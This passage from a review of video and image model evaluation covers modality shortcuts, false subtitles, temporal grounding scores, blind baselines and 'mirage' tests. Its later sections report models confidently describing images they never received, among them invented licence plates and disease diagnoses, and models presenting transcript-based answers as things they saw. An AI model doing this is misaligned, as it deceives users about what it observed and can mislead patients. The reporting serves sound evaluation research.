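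Park and colleagues then gave four older video models mismatched inputs from TVQA, either the right subtitles with pictures from another show or the right pictures with the wrong subtitles. The table shows the models' average accuracy. The 61.5% for original inputs on video-biased questions is the average of the four published scores, used because the paper's printed average of 64.4% doesn't match them.

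| Questions | Original (%) | Wrong subtitles (%) | Wrong pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtitle-biased | 85.7 | 34.3 | 83.2 |
| Video-biased | 61.5 | 60.2 | 42.1 |

The models lost far more accuracy when the important channel was wrong, so the sorting clearly reflected a real difference between the questions. But they still answered 42.1% of the video-biased questions correctly with pictures from another show, about twice the chance accuracy of 20%. Three of the four models had trained on TVQA and may have learned its patterns.

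### When picture and sound conflict, or one is missing

In *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025) tested what models do when a video's sound doesn't match its picture. They selected 658 short clips in which a visible object makes the only prominent sound, such as a ringing church bell. They made a second version of each clip with the sound of something else, such as a barking dog. For every clip, the model had to choose one label for the picture and one for the sound.

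| Model | Picture, matching sound (%) | Picture, conflicting sound (%) | Sound, matching picture (%) | Sound, conflicting picture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.9 | 95.3 | 60.4 | 25.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96.7 | 91.9 | 57.2 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 92.9 | 83.7 | 57.4 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 76.7 | 58.7 | 46.6 | 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, after extra training | 94.7 | 94.4 | 88.1 | 79.8 |

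Without extra training, all four models did much worse at naming the sound when the picture conflicted with it. Conflicting sound had a smaller effect on how well they named what was in the picture. So in these clips, the models used the picture in place of the sound more often than the reverse.

Removing the sound or the picture showed this substitution more clearly. When Chen and colleagues replaced the sound with silence, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the original sound correctly 95.6% of the time, compared with 60.4% when it had the sound. It must have inferred the sound from the picture. Models can also use sound in place of the picture. When the frames were black, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B still chose the right label for the original picture on 45.3% of the clips.

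The models had to pick a label in those tests, so Chen and colleagues repeated them with "none of the above" as an option. With black frames, this was the only correct answer to the question about the picture, but Gemini 2.0 Flash chose it in only 3.04% of trials. When asked about the sound of a silent clip, the model chose "none of the above" in 1.06% of trials. It could still infer an answer from the other channel, since a bark is good evidence of a dog. But "dog" is the wrong answer to a question about what a black screen shows, and a user who read it couldn't tell that the model had inferred it from the sound.

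The extra training used 13,277 clips, most of them with swapped sound, and rewarded Qwen2.5-Omni-7B for answering from the channel the question asked about. It included no clips with a missing channel and no "none of the above" option. Even so, the model chose that option for black frames 90.3% of the time after training, up from 10.9%. For silent clips, the rate fell from 9.9% to zero.

Chen and colleagues' results indicate that the trained model had largely stopped inferring sounds from pictures, although they suggest that it still did so. When it had to choose a label for a silent clip, it picked the one matching the picture only 16.2% of the time, down from 54.4% before training. However, it chose some other label instead of reporting that there was no sound. A model can therefore learn which channel to use without learning to recognize when that channel is empty.

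### Questions about films with and without the dialogue

Shaar, Thymes and colleagues built the *MovieRecapsQA* benchmark from movie recaps, which are YouTube videos where a narrator retells a film over its key scenes. They transcribed the narration of 60 recaps, then had GPT-4.1 extract facts from the transcripts and write 8,231 open-ended questions. Each model received about 73 seconds of recap footage without the narration, plus the film's subtitles for the matching scenes. Another language model then rated each answer's factual accuracy from 0 to 5.

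The benchmark labels each question by whether it depends on dialogue, the picture or both. The table shows average ratings for four commercial models from 2024 and 2025.

| Question depends on | Frames and dialogue | Frames only | Dialogue only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 3.63 | 3.15 | 4.12 |
| The picture | 3.15 | 3.06 | 3.88 |
| Both | 3.46 | 3.21 | 4.16 |

The models did best without the frames, even on questions about the picture. Shaar and colleagues conclude that the frames disrupted the models' answers. Three open models showed almost no such effect, with changes between −0.01 and +0.10 when the frames were removed.

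The scoring is another possible explanation. The model that rated the answers was given the subtitles as well as the extracted facts, so it could confirm statements taken from the dialogue. It had no footage, so it may have marked down correct visual details that the narrator hadn't mentioned. The films also include well-known titles such as *Fight Club* and *Avatar*. A few lines of dialogue might be enough for a model being tested to recognize the film and recall the plot from training.

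Running the models with neither frames nor dialogue would show how much they could guess, and using ratings from people who had watched the footage would avoid relying on a text-based scorer. Without these checks, the result is good evidence that adding frames lowered the ratings, but weak evidence that dialogue can answer questions about the picture.

### False captions, subtitles and titles

When the accompanying text is true, an answer taken from it looks the same as one taken from the picture, but false text makes the two differ. Chen and colleagues placed a one-word false caption before the question, such as "Vehicle" for a clip with no vehicle. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy on questions about the picture fell from 76.7% to 37.8%. Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 16.9 points, but Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 1.9 and Qwen3-Omni-30B only 0.6. A false label had little effect on the stronger models when the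 clip showed one obvious object.

Yang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *INFACT*, placed false subtitles on the frames themselves. For example, a video of someone opening a door might have a subtitle about closing it. They compared these with garbled subtitles that were out of step with the video, and measured how many of a model's originally correct answers survived. These are the results on questions that the video itself can answer:

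| Model | Correct answers kept with misleading subtitles (%) | Correct answers kept with garbled subtitles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.4 | 96.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.3 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 71.8 | 97.5 |

Text that was merely distracting had little effect on the models, so the effect of the misleading subtitles came mostly from their meaning. The first column probably understates this effect because Yang and colleagues mixed misleading subtitles with irrelevant ones.

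*VisualTrust* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains the most careful test of false text. It used three versions of each video, one with no added text, one with a true statement on screen, and one with a false statement that differed in a single fact, such as giving the number of people as three instead of four. The questions asked about the scene rather than the added text, and the false statement always supported one particular wrong option. Across 5,063 cases and eleven models, average accuracy was 90.1% without added text, 98.5% with the true statement and 51.9% with the false one.

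When a false statement was added as text, 42.8% of the answers that had been correct without it changed to the option it supported, and only 0.6% changed to another wrong option. This rules out the explanation that the text simply covered something important or confused the models. The newest Gemini models were least affected, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still changed 23.4% of its correct answers. In a similar test on Video-MME, *When Text Hijacks Vision* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-235B scored 41.8 points lower when the frames displayed a wrong answer option.

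Asking a model to review its answer helped little. On 500 of the videos, Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy with false text reached at most 70.0% after a review. They had more success when the model worked in separate steps. It first looked for contradictions without seeing the answer options, then chose which material to mask, and finally answered from the edited video with no record of the earlier steps. This raised the accuracy of three commercial models from 47.2–64.0% to 81.8–85.2%.

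On-screen text is part of the frames, so a model that repeats it has used the video. A title or description is a separate input, so a model can repeat it without using any frames. Controlled experiments that change only a video's title are hard to find. *Not all Fake News is Written* (2023) presents a dataset for detecting misleading video headlines, which is a different task from describing a video without being influenced by a misleading headline.

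*Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?* (2026) gave an older model, InternVL2, a show's true title, a question and five options, but no video. InternVL2 scored 17.8% on one show and 19.4% on another, slightly below the 20% expected by chance, so the title evidently didn't help it answer questions about the shows' characters. A newer model might know the shows better, and many online titles reveal far more than a show's name.

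Zhu and colleagues found that false on-screen statements about a video's overall subject, such as making fries instead of chips, changed only 7.7% of correct answers. False statements about whether something happened or how it ended changed 72.1%. A title that names the wrong subject may therefore mislead a model less than one that gives the wrong outcome. An evaluator could test this by moving the same true and false statements from the screen to the title field and leaving the video unchanged.

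### When a transcript is enough

Whether a transcript can replace a video depends on what the user wants to know. In *What Does the Model See?*, Pipal, Vogel and Wack (2026) had six open models classify 603 German-language news videos from TikTok. Seven categories depended mainly on the story's content, such as whether it was about a conflict. Two others concerned the visual set-up and whether there was music. The table gives the average macro-F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that gives rare and common answers equal weight. Every input included the post's caption, hashtags and news outlet, and the video input included sound.

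| Model | Story: caption and tags only | Story: with transcript | Story: with video | Set-up and music: with transcript | Set-up and music: with video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Nemotron-3 Nano Omni | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
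| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.80 |

For the story categories, three models did better with the transcript and three with the video. The two Gemma models and Qwen3-Omni reached most of their video scores with the caption and tags alone. For set-up and music, all six did better with the video, though Gemma 4 12B only slightly. News videos often give the same information in speech, text and pictures, so a transcript is probably a better substitute here than for a sports clip or a silent demonstration.

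Giving a model both text and video rarely helped. In tests that also covered hateful videos and sitcom clips, Pipal and colleagues compared the combined input with the better of the two separate inputs and found a median difference of almost zero. Each input produced some correct answers that the other didn't, but the models usually failed to combine the information.

A transcript is a legitimate source for a quotation or the topic of a news report, and may give a better answer than the video. It is a poor source for what people did, how they looked or what was on the screen if nobody mentioned it. Speech can also differ from the action, as when a cook names one ingredient and adds another. A transcript can also lose some of a speech's tone. Pipal and colleagues cite a study in which people rated parliamentary speeches from video and from transcripts, and the transcripts preserved how positive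 or negative a speech was but not its emotional intensity.

An answer based on a transcript is misleading if the model presents it as something it saw, as can happen when chatbots describe YouTube videos from their metadata. Checking the answer against the same transcript won't expose the problem. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) used language models to check claims about YouTube videos, giving them the transcript, description and title but not the picture. Such a check can show that the text supports a claim, but not that the event appeared on screen.

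## Temporal grounding: asking the model when it happened

A model that has found an event in a video should be able to give the time it happened. Temporal grounding is the task of giving the start and end times of the part of a video that matches a description or supports an answer. *Temporal Sentence Grounding in Videos*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022), uses the example "A person is putting clothes in the washing machine", where the correct answer is 9.6 to 24.5 seconds. A time looks much harder to guess than one of four options, but guessing is easier when events tend to fall in the same places, as they do in many benchmarks, and when an answer doesn't have to be exact to count as correct.

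### Intersection over union and recall

The usual score for a time span is intersection over union, or IoU. It divides the overlap of the predicted and true spans by the total time the two cover:

IoU = overlap / (true length + predicted length − overlap)

If a model answers 12 to 27 seconds in the washing machine example, its span overlaps the true one for 12.5 seconds. The two spans together cover 17.4 seconds, so the IoU is 12.5/17.4, or 0.72.

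Recall at a threshold is the share of descriptions for which a model's span has an IoU above a set value, usually 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Most studies count only the model's first answer, as do the recall figures below. The threshold is 0.5 unless stated otherwise.

A program that gives the same answer for every video of a given length can often pass this threshold. In Charades-STA, a widely used dataset of everyday activities at home, events tend to start at the beginning of the video and last about 20% of its length. Videos in *Charades-TimeLens*, a corrected version, average 29.3 seconds, according to *When Rewards Disagree* (2026). Suppose a program answers "0 to 6 seconds" for every 30-second video. If someone opens a door from 0 to 8 seconds, the overlap is 6 seconds and the combined span is 8, so the IoU is 0.75 and the guess passes. It would pass for any event that starts at zero and lasts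 between 3 and 12 seconds. A program that always answers with the whole video would also pass whenever the event fills more than half of it.

### Guessing the time without the video

Otani, Nakashima and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Hidden Challenges in Query-Based Video Moment Retrieval*, measured how far such guesses go. They used Charades-STA, whose videos show people acting out short scripts, and ActivityNet Captions, which has 19,209 YouTube videos. They built three blind baselines:

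- The position-only baseline uses neither the video nor the description. It draws 100 spans from the distribution of start times and lengths in the training data, and picks the most probable one.
- The first-verb baseline uses one word of the description. It has a separate distribution for each of the 50 most common verbs, because events described with "open" tend to come early in Charades-STA and those with "leave" often come at the end. For other verbs it falls back on the position-only baseline.
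- The full-sentence baseline, Blind-TAN, is a version of 2D-TAN, a leading neural network of the time. Otani and colleagues replaced its video features with a grid of learned values for the possible spans, and trained it only on descriptions and times.

Spans chosen at random passed the 0.5 threshold for 10.8% of descriptions in Charades-STA and 13.6% in ActivityNet Captions. On Charades-STA, the first-verb baseline beat several neural networks that had access to the video, including ACRN, CTRL and ABLR. On ActivityNet Captions, the two simpler baselines did worse than the neural networks. Descriptions in that dataset contain 2.2 verbs on average, so the first verb leaves out many clues. But Blind-TAN came close to the best of the neural networks, 2D-TAN, which scored 44.8%.

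A system that beats the blind baselines may still make little use of the video. To test this, Otani and colleagues cut the test videos into short segments and shuffled them, but kept the original times as the correct answers. A system that looks for the event should now point to its new position and lose accuracy. 2D-TAN's scores stayed almost the same on both datasets, and 67.9% of its answers on ActivityNet Captions didn't change. SCDM, the leading system on Charades-STA, did much worse there with shuffled videos but no worse on ActivityNet Captions.

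This temporal grounding result is stronger evidence than a stable score on shuffled frames in video question answering. Shuffling often leaves the correct answer to a question unchanged, but when it moves an event, the correct time changes too.

To measure how well people do the task, Otani and colleagues collected five new annotations for each of about 2,300 descriptions. People did worse than the best systems when scored against the original times. On average they reached 42.8% on Charades-STA, compared with 51.7% for SCDM, and 35.4% on ActivityNet Captions, compared with 44.8% for 2D-TAN. One reason is that a description may fit several moments. For example, one video shows gymnasts repeatedly practicing jumps, but the dataset accepts only one span. Otani and colleagues therefore scored people and systems against the new annotations too, once using whichever annotation was closest and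 once using the one that agreed best with the others.

| | Charades-STA, closest (%) | Charades-STA, most typical (%) | ActivityNet, closest (%) | ActivityNet, most typical (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-verb baseline | 36.5 | 18.7 | 33.5 | 16.0 |
| 2D-TAN | 51.7 | 24.9 | 60.2 | 36.6 |
| SCDM | 59.5 | 34.5 | 50.4 | 31.2 |
| People | 83.3 | 66.8 | 72.4 | 52.3 |

People clearly outperformed the systems on the new annotations. The systems had probably benefited on the original data from learning its patterns, which the people had no chance to study. Even on the new annotations for Charades-STA, guessing from one verb scored more than half as high as SCDM.

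All three baselines used the training split of the same dataset to learn when events tend to occur in its videos, as did the systems they were compared with. They therefore measure how well a model can score on a benchmark by guessing, much like the blind models that Brown and colleagues trained on benchmark questions. A general model that never trained on Charades-STA may not have learned when events tend to occur in its videos, in which case a blind baseline like these overstates how much of the model's score could come from guessing.

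### The video without the description

The reverse test gives a system the video without the description of the event to find. Bao and Mu (2022), in *Learning Sample Importance for Cross-Scenario Video Temporal Grounding*, erased the description from the input of trained systems. On ActivityNet Captions, 2D-TAN scored 27.6% without the description, compared with 44.5% with it and 14.0% for random guessing, so it kept about 45% of its lead over random guessing.

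Bao and Mu give two reasons why a system can score well while ignoring the request. Some time spans are correct more often than others, and some activities are described more often. A system that has learned that people describe cooking more often than cutting can pick the cooking scene using the video but not the request. The video-only score alone doesn't show how much came from recognizing popular activities and how much from choosing common time spans.

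The advantage disappeared on other datasets. Bao and Mu trained their own video-only system on ActivityNet Captions and tested it on Charades-STA, where it scored 6.7%, compared with 11.9% for random guessing. Systems with both inputs also did badly. 2D-TAN, for example, fell to 15.8%, about four points above random guessing. The lost shortcuts probably explain part of that fall, but the scripted home scenes in Charades-STA also look different from the YouTube videos 2D-TAN had trained on.

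Re-splitting a dataset avoids changing the type of video. Yuan and colleagues found that the training and test parts of both benchmarks had almost the same distribution of event times. In 2021 they reorganized the data into Charades-CD and ActivityNet-CD, each with one test set where event times are distributed as in training and another where they are distributed differently. *Towards Debiasing Temporal Sentence Grounding in Video* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) tested the VSLNet system on Charades-CD, along with versions of it that received only one of the two inputs.

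| Event times in the test set | Description only (%) | Video only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 29.7 | 30.4 | 60.5 |
| Different from training | 15.2 | 16.7 | 48.2 |

In the last column, VSLNet falls by 12.3 points and the two partial versions by 14.5 and 13.7. VSLNet's lead over the better of them was about 30 points on the first test set and 31 on the second. Zhang, Sun and colleagues take the fall as a failure to generalize, but VSLNet probably lost the help it got from typical event times and seems to have kept its ability to match a description to a video.

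Zhang, Sun and colleagues also cut irrelevant footage from the start and end of training videos. Cutting moves an event to a different relative position without changing what it looks like. The cuts lowered the share of training examples in the overrepresented positions from 38.8% to 21.8%.

### Answers that must come with a time

Temporal grounding can also test whether a model's answer is based on the right part of the video. *Can I Trust Your Answer?* (2023) introduced NExT-GQA, which adds timestamps to the NExT-QA questions about why events happened and in what order. Annotators marked 10,531 moments that support the answers to 8,911 questions. In the test set, these moments average 6.7 seconds and the videos 39.5 seconds.

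NExT-GQA uses intersection over prediction, or IoP, in its main score:

IoP = overlap / predicted length

One clear frame can be enough to support an answer, so the predicted span has to lie within the marked moment but doesn't have to cover all of it. The combined score, Acc@GQA, counts a question as correct only if the answer is right and the IoP is at least 0.5.

The most accurate model, FrozenBiLM, answered 69.1% of the questions correctly, but its combined score was only 15.8%. People answered 93.3% correctly and had a combined score of 82.1%. The 15.8% is a share of all questions, although the paper's introduction describes it as the share of correct answers that had the right time. About 23% of FrozenBiLM's correct answers had the right time, compared with 88% of people's.

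The published scores also give the frequency of each combination of answer and time:

| Answer | Time | FrozenBiLM (%) | People (%) | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 15.8 | 82.1 | The answer may rest on the right moment, though text or luck can also produce both |
| Right | Wrong | 53.3 | 11.2 | The model may have guessed, used another part of the video, or failed to express the time |
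| Wrong | Right | 6.3 | 4.1 | The model may have found the moment but misread it |
| Wrong | Wrong | 24.6 | 2.6 | The model may have missed the event, or never received the frames that show it |

A model that answers correctly but gives the wrong time may have guessed, but it may also have used a scene the annotators didn't mark. If the question is why a baby cried, for example, the annotators may have marked only the fall, though a later scene also makes the cause clear. A correct time can be better evidence of watching than a correct answer alone, even when the model's answer is wrong. If the time is hard to guess and no text reveals it, the model must have found the event in the video, although an ordinary benchmark would count only the error.

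Whether FrozenBiLM gave the right time span was almost unrelated to whether it answered correctly. It answered 69.1% of all questions correctly and gave the right span for 22.1%. If the two were independent, both would be right for 0.691 × 0.221, or 15.3%, of the questions, compared with the observed 15.8%.

The times themselves were also close to chance. The paper's random baseline, which has a right time for only 8.7% of the questions, is too weak a comparison for the 22.1%. Its IoP and IoU scores are identical, which happens when every predicted span contains the whole marked moment, so the baseline was probably the entire video, a poor guess under IoP. Its mean score implies that the marked moments fill about 21% of a video, so a program that picked a single instant at random would be right about 21% of the time.

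The researchers inferred these times from FrozenBiLM's attention, the weights with which it combines information from different frames, rather than from its text output. They took a span around the frame with the highest weight. The low score may partly mean that attention is a poor guide to what the model used.

A more direct experiment avoids this problem by changing which frames the model receives:

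| Input | FrozenBiLM (%) | Temp[CLIP] (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Frames from the whole video | 69.1 | 59.4 |
| Only frames from the marked moment | 68.5 | 59.8 |
| Only frames from outside it | 68.2 | 59.1 |
| No video, with a model trained on text alone | 56.7 | 50.3 |

The video added 12.4 points to FrozenBiLM's score, so the model used it. But almost all of that gain remained when the researchers removed the moment that was supposed to contain the evidence. The people, objects and setting visible in the rest of the video were apparently enough to produce most of the improvement.

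### The 2024 follow-up study

In *VideoQA in the Era of LLMs*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024) repeated these tests with more models, including GPT-4o. Requiring the right time as well as the right answer lowered every model's accuracy by more than 40%. Specialized models built on large language models beat an older system, CoVGT, by about 10 points on ordinary accuracy but by only about 2 on the combined score. Most of their advantage therefore came from questions where they didn't locate the evidence.

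GPT-4o was a partial exception. It and LLoVi, a system in which GPT-4 reads captions, had the highest combined scores without any training on the benchmark. GPT-4o and SeViLA also had the largest differences in accuracy between relevant and irrelevant frames. That difference is better evidence than the combined score that an answer depends on the right moment.

Xiao and colleagues also tested whether models keep or change their answers when they should:

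- They rewrote about 1,000 questions so that the options listed the same actions in different orders. Most models changed more than 70% of their answers and lost more than 30% in accuracy, although the videos were the same. GPT-4o did best.
- They edited the wrong options so that most of them mentioned objects visible in the video. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 9.9%. When the edited options instead repeated words from the question, it fell by 2.6%. Part of its original success had come from choosing the option that named something on screen.
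- They shuffled the words of the questions. Models kept 86% to 97% of their accuracy on multiple-choice questions, probably because the options and a few key words were enough.
- They shuffled the frames, which barely changed any model's accuracy. But GPT-4o changed its answers four to five times as often as the others.

As in Lee's tests, new right answers had largely offset new wrong ones, so GPT-4o's stable accuracy hid its greater sensitivity to frame order.

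### Short clues in long videos

A randomly chosen instant in a 40-second clip has a fair chance of falling within the right moment. *CG-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes a lucky guess much less likely by using longer videos. It has 12,129 multiple-choice questions about 1,219 videos that average 27 minutes. Annotators marked the clues for each answer, and a clue averages 19 seconds, little more than 1% of the average video length.

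The combined score, acc.@IoU, counts an answer only if the model picks the right option and its IoU is above a threshold, and averages the results for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5. The main results include GPT-4o with no video as a blind baseline.

| | Right answer (%) | Right answer and time (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 14.2 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o, text only | 16.8 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.2 | 2.53 |
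| GPT-4o | 45.2 | 4.38 |
| People | 90.3 | 29.8 |

GPT-4o's combined score of 4.38% is nearly thirty times its blind score, so it did find some of the clues. People who had watched the whole video still lost two-thirds of their score when they had to give times, which suggests that many disagreed with the annotators about where a clue began and ended. The fall in GPT-4o's score from 45.2% to 4.38% therefore exaggerates how often it answered without finding the evidence. But it still did much worse than people, giving a right time for about 10% of its right answers, compared with 33% for people.

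CG-Bench also has a test that doesn't ask for a time. It compares accuracy on the whole video with accuracy on only the part that contains the clue:

clue recovery rate = min(whole-video accuracy, clue-only accuracy) / clue-only accuracy

GPT-4o scored 58.3% with the clue alone, so its recovery rate was 45.2/58.3, or 77.5%. A rate below 100% suggests that the model has trouble finding the clue in a long video, but frame sampling accounts for some of the loss. GPT-4o received 128 frames per video, about one every 13 seconds, so a typical clue got one or two frames, compared with 32 when the model saw the clue alone. People's scores also fell, to 59.9%, when they saw only 128 frames.

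### Results for newer models

Newer benchmarks have better annotations. *TimeLens* (2025) corrected three popular grounding datasets after finding, for example, inaccurate times for 34.9% of the samples in Charades-STA. The corrections reversed the rankings. On the old data, some open models had beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led them clearly on the new data. These are recall scores at the 0.5 threshold on the corrected sets:

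| Model | Charades (%) | ActivityNet (%) | QVHighlights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.8 | 31.0 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 42.0 | 44.9 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.4 | 51.2 | 64.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.1 | 64.2 | 75.9 |
| TimeLens-8B | 63.0 | 58.4 | 71.6 |

The annotation rules for *TimeLens* exclude descriptions that reveal when in the video an event happens, such as "ending credits". But the main results include no blind baseline. Correcting the annotated times doesn't guarantee that events are spread evenly over the videos, so it's unclear how much of each score a model could get by guessing from position alone. This matters most for TimeLens-8B, which was trained specifically for temporal grounding and may have learned where events usually fall.

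*VideoZeroBench* (Meng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models on 500 difficult questions about videos that average 11 minutes. The model has to write a short answer, such as a number or a name. When it gives a time interval, the interval counts as right if its IoU with the correct one exceeds 0.3. In the hardest test, the model is also given the times of certain frames and has to draw boxes around the evidence in them.

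| | Answer, with the time given (%) | Answer, no hints (%) | Answer and time right (%) | Answer, time and boxes right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.4 | 9.6 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 18.0 | 10.6 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 22.2 | 18.8 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 33.0 | 24.8 | 14.2 | 1.8 |
| People, on 50 questions | – | 67.6 | 63.5 | 55.8 |

At least 57% of Gemini-3.7-Flash's correct answers came with a correct time, compared with 34% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 94% for people. The true shares may be higher, because 58 questions have no marked time and can't count toward the combined score. Gemini also received the full video with sound, while GPT-5.6-Sol received at most 96 frames, about one every seven seconds in a video of average length.

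The scores in the last column are so low partly because the models are poor at drawing boxes. A model can read a small sign correctly and still misplace the box around it. The third column is therefore the better measure of whether a model found the evidence.

These main results also lack a blind baseline, but this matters less than it does for *TimeLens*. Many of the questions depend on a single frame or a few seconds, so a guessed span would rarely overlap enough to pass. The written answers are also harder to guess than multiple-choice options, although a blind test would still be useful for answers that are small numbers or common words.

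Other benchmarks from 2026 show similar gaps. On the first-person recordings in *S-EMBER* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 54.4% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but its combined score for answer and time was 29.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 41.8% and 11.7%. On NExT-GQA, *Chain-of-Glimpse* (2026) reports a combined score of 32.1% for a system that searches a video step by step. That is about twice FrozenBiLM's score but far below the 82.1% for people.

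Models can also rank differently on their answers than on their evidence. In *EG-VQA* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna gave more correct answers than EG-Reasoner, a smaller open model (32.1% to 26.9% under strict scoring), but EG-Reasoner was better at locating evidence (37.9 to 32.8). *GroundedVDR* (2026) found a similar split among agents that combine a video with web research. GPT-5.6 Sol had the most correct answers (76.0%), but Claude Opus 4.8 recovered the most of the required video evidence (43.5%).

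Blind baselines are easy to add to such results. *TimeBlind* (2026), which tests understanding of change over time without asking for time spans, reports that GPT-5's score fell from 46.3% to 1.5% without the video. For temporal grounding, an evaluator needs both the model's own guess from the text and a guess based only on where events usually fall in the benchmark, because a general model may not know those positions.

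### What a correct time leaves open

A model can get the correct time of an event from text. A transcript usually lists when each sentence begins, so the model can look up when someone mentions the event. *Can I Trust Your Answer?* rejected TVQA as a source of visual evidence partly because TVQA's time labels favor finding the right subtitle.

In CG-Bench, Chen, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o different combinations of frames, subtitles and timestamps for a set of subtitled videos. For this experiment, they counted a time as right if it overlapped with the clue at all.

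| Input | Right answer (%) | Right answer and time (%) | Mean IoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | 51.8 | 10.7 | 3.4 |
| Frames with timestamps | 51.6 | 20.4 | 5.7 |
| The same, plus subtitles | 53.2 | 22.3 | 7.8 |
| The same, with timestamps on the subtitles | 54.9 | 26.7 | 9.7 |

Adding timestamps to the frames nearly doubled GPT-4o's combined score but left its answer accuracy unchanged. Without them, the model often gave the right answer but had no reliable way to work out when the event happened. A wrong time may therefore mean only that the frames had no timestamps.

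Adding timestamps to the subtitles raised the combined score by another 4.4 points, though the pictures were the same. The model probably took some of its times at least partly from the subtitles. To find out how many, an evaluator could give the model only the subtitles and ask for times, or shift the subtitles by 30 seconds relative to the pictures. If the model's answers shift too, it is taking the times from the text.

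A model can also choose an answer first and then search for a moment that fits. If it answers from general knowledge that a man descending a cliff used a rope, it can look for a rope in the video and give a correct time. The model needs the video to find the rope, but it didn't use the video to choose its answer.

Meng and colleagues ask for the answer and the time in separate prompts. Passing their test shows that the model can answer the question and locate the evidence, but not that it used this evidence to answer. Asking for both at once can change the answer. When Xiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o to name the frames it had used, its accuracy on NExT-GQA rose from 49.0% to 64.7%. The request may have made the model look more carefully, in which case the result is weak evidence of how it answers without that request.

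An evaluator can test whether an answer depends on the moment a model names by removing that moment from the video and asking again. If the answer stays the same, the model either didn't need the moment or found the same information elsewhere. A stricter test is to replace the moment with altered footage that supports a different answer, because a model that relies on the moment should change its answer to match.

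## What models say when no image or video was supplied

Evaluators who remove the whole video, rather than one moment of it, can measure how often the model still picks the right answer, which is the blind baseline, and how often it claims to have seen something. Suppose a model gets a question about the speed on a car dashboard, but no footage. A reply that no video arrived and that the best guess is 55 is honest. A reply that the dashboard clearly shows 55 falsely claims to have seen it. If 55 is correct, both replies raise the blind baseline equally. A missing-input test counts the false claims, whether or not the number is right.

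Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) named this behavior in *Mirage*. They define a mirage as a description of an image the model never received, given without any sign of doubt. They distinguish it from hallucination, in which a model makes up details within a genuine task, such as an extra object in a real photograph.

### Phantom-0 and the mirage rate

Phantom-0, their test, has 200 open-ended questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories that range from chest X-rays and birds to license plates and floor plans. Asadi and colleagues sent each question as text alone, with no other instructions and no hint that an image was missing. A few questions would also make sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon, so they added a request to answer from the image. GPT-5 then judged the responses:

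mirage rate = 100% − share of responses that mention a missing image or express uncertainty

The tested models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, had average mirage rates above 60%. Some newer versions did worse than their predecessors.

Many of the invented details were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas license plate number, BYR 3342, and a count of 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Three models gave different answers to a question about a celestial object, naming Mars, Saturn and the Moon.

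Common additions to the prompt made the problem worse. Evaluators often tell a model to base its statements on the visual evidence, because this improves its answers when there is an image. With that instruction, most models had mirage rates of 90% to 100%. Rates also rose sharply when the prompt began by stating that it had one attachment. That false statement gives a model some justification for answering as if an image existed, but not for inventing details such as a license plate. Models reported the missing image more often in ordinary chat apps than through the programming interface that developers use, but falsely stating that there was an attachment removed most of that difference.

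The mirage rate only approximates how often models invent descriptions. GPT-5 checked each response for an admission that the input was missing or a sign of doubt, so a one-word answer such as "Saturn" counted as a mirage even though it described nothing. A detailed invention that began with "this is probably" may not have been counted. The first error raises the rate and the second lowers it, but the published rates don't show how large either is. Rates for single categories are also unreliable because each is based on ten responses, so one response changes the rate by ten percentage points.

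### Invented diagnoses

In a separate experiment, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a medical image that they hadn't attached. They made the request 200 times for each of five image types: a skin mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together were more common. The diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

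These frequencies don't estimate how often a patient would get a false diagnosis after a failed upload, because the experiment covered only one model and used a prompt that falsely said an image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis. The bias toward disease may come from the training data. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, point out that images enter training data because they are noteworthy, so a model that imagines a typical medical image will often imagine a disease. A patient can't tell from such a report that the model never received the image.

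### How much accuracy remains

Asadi and colleagues also tested how well models do on benchmarks without the images:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

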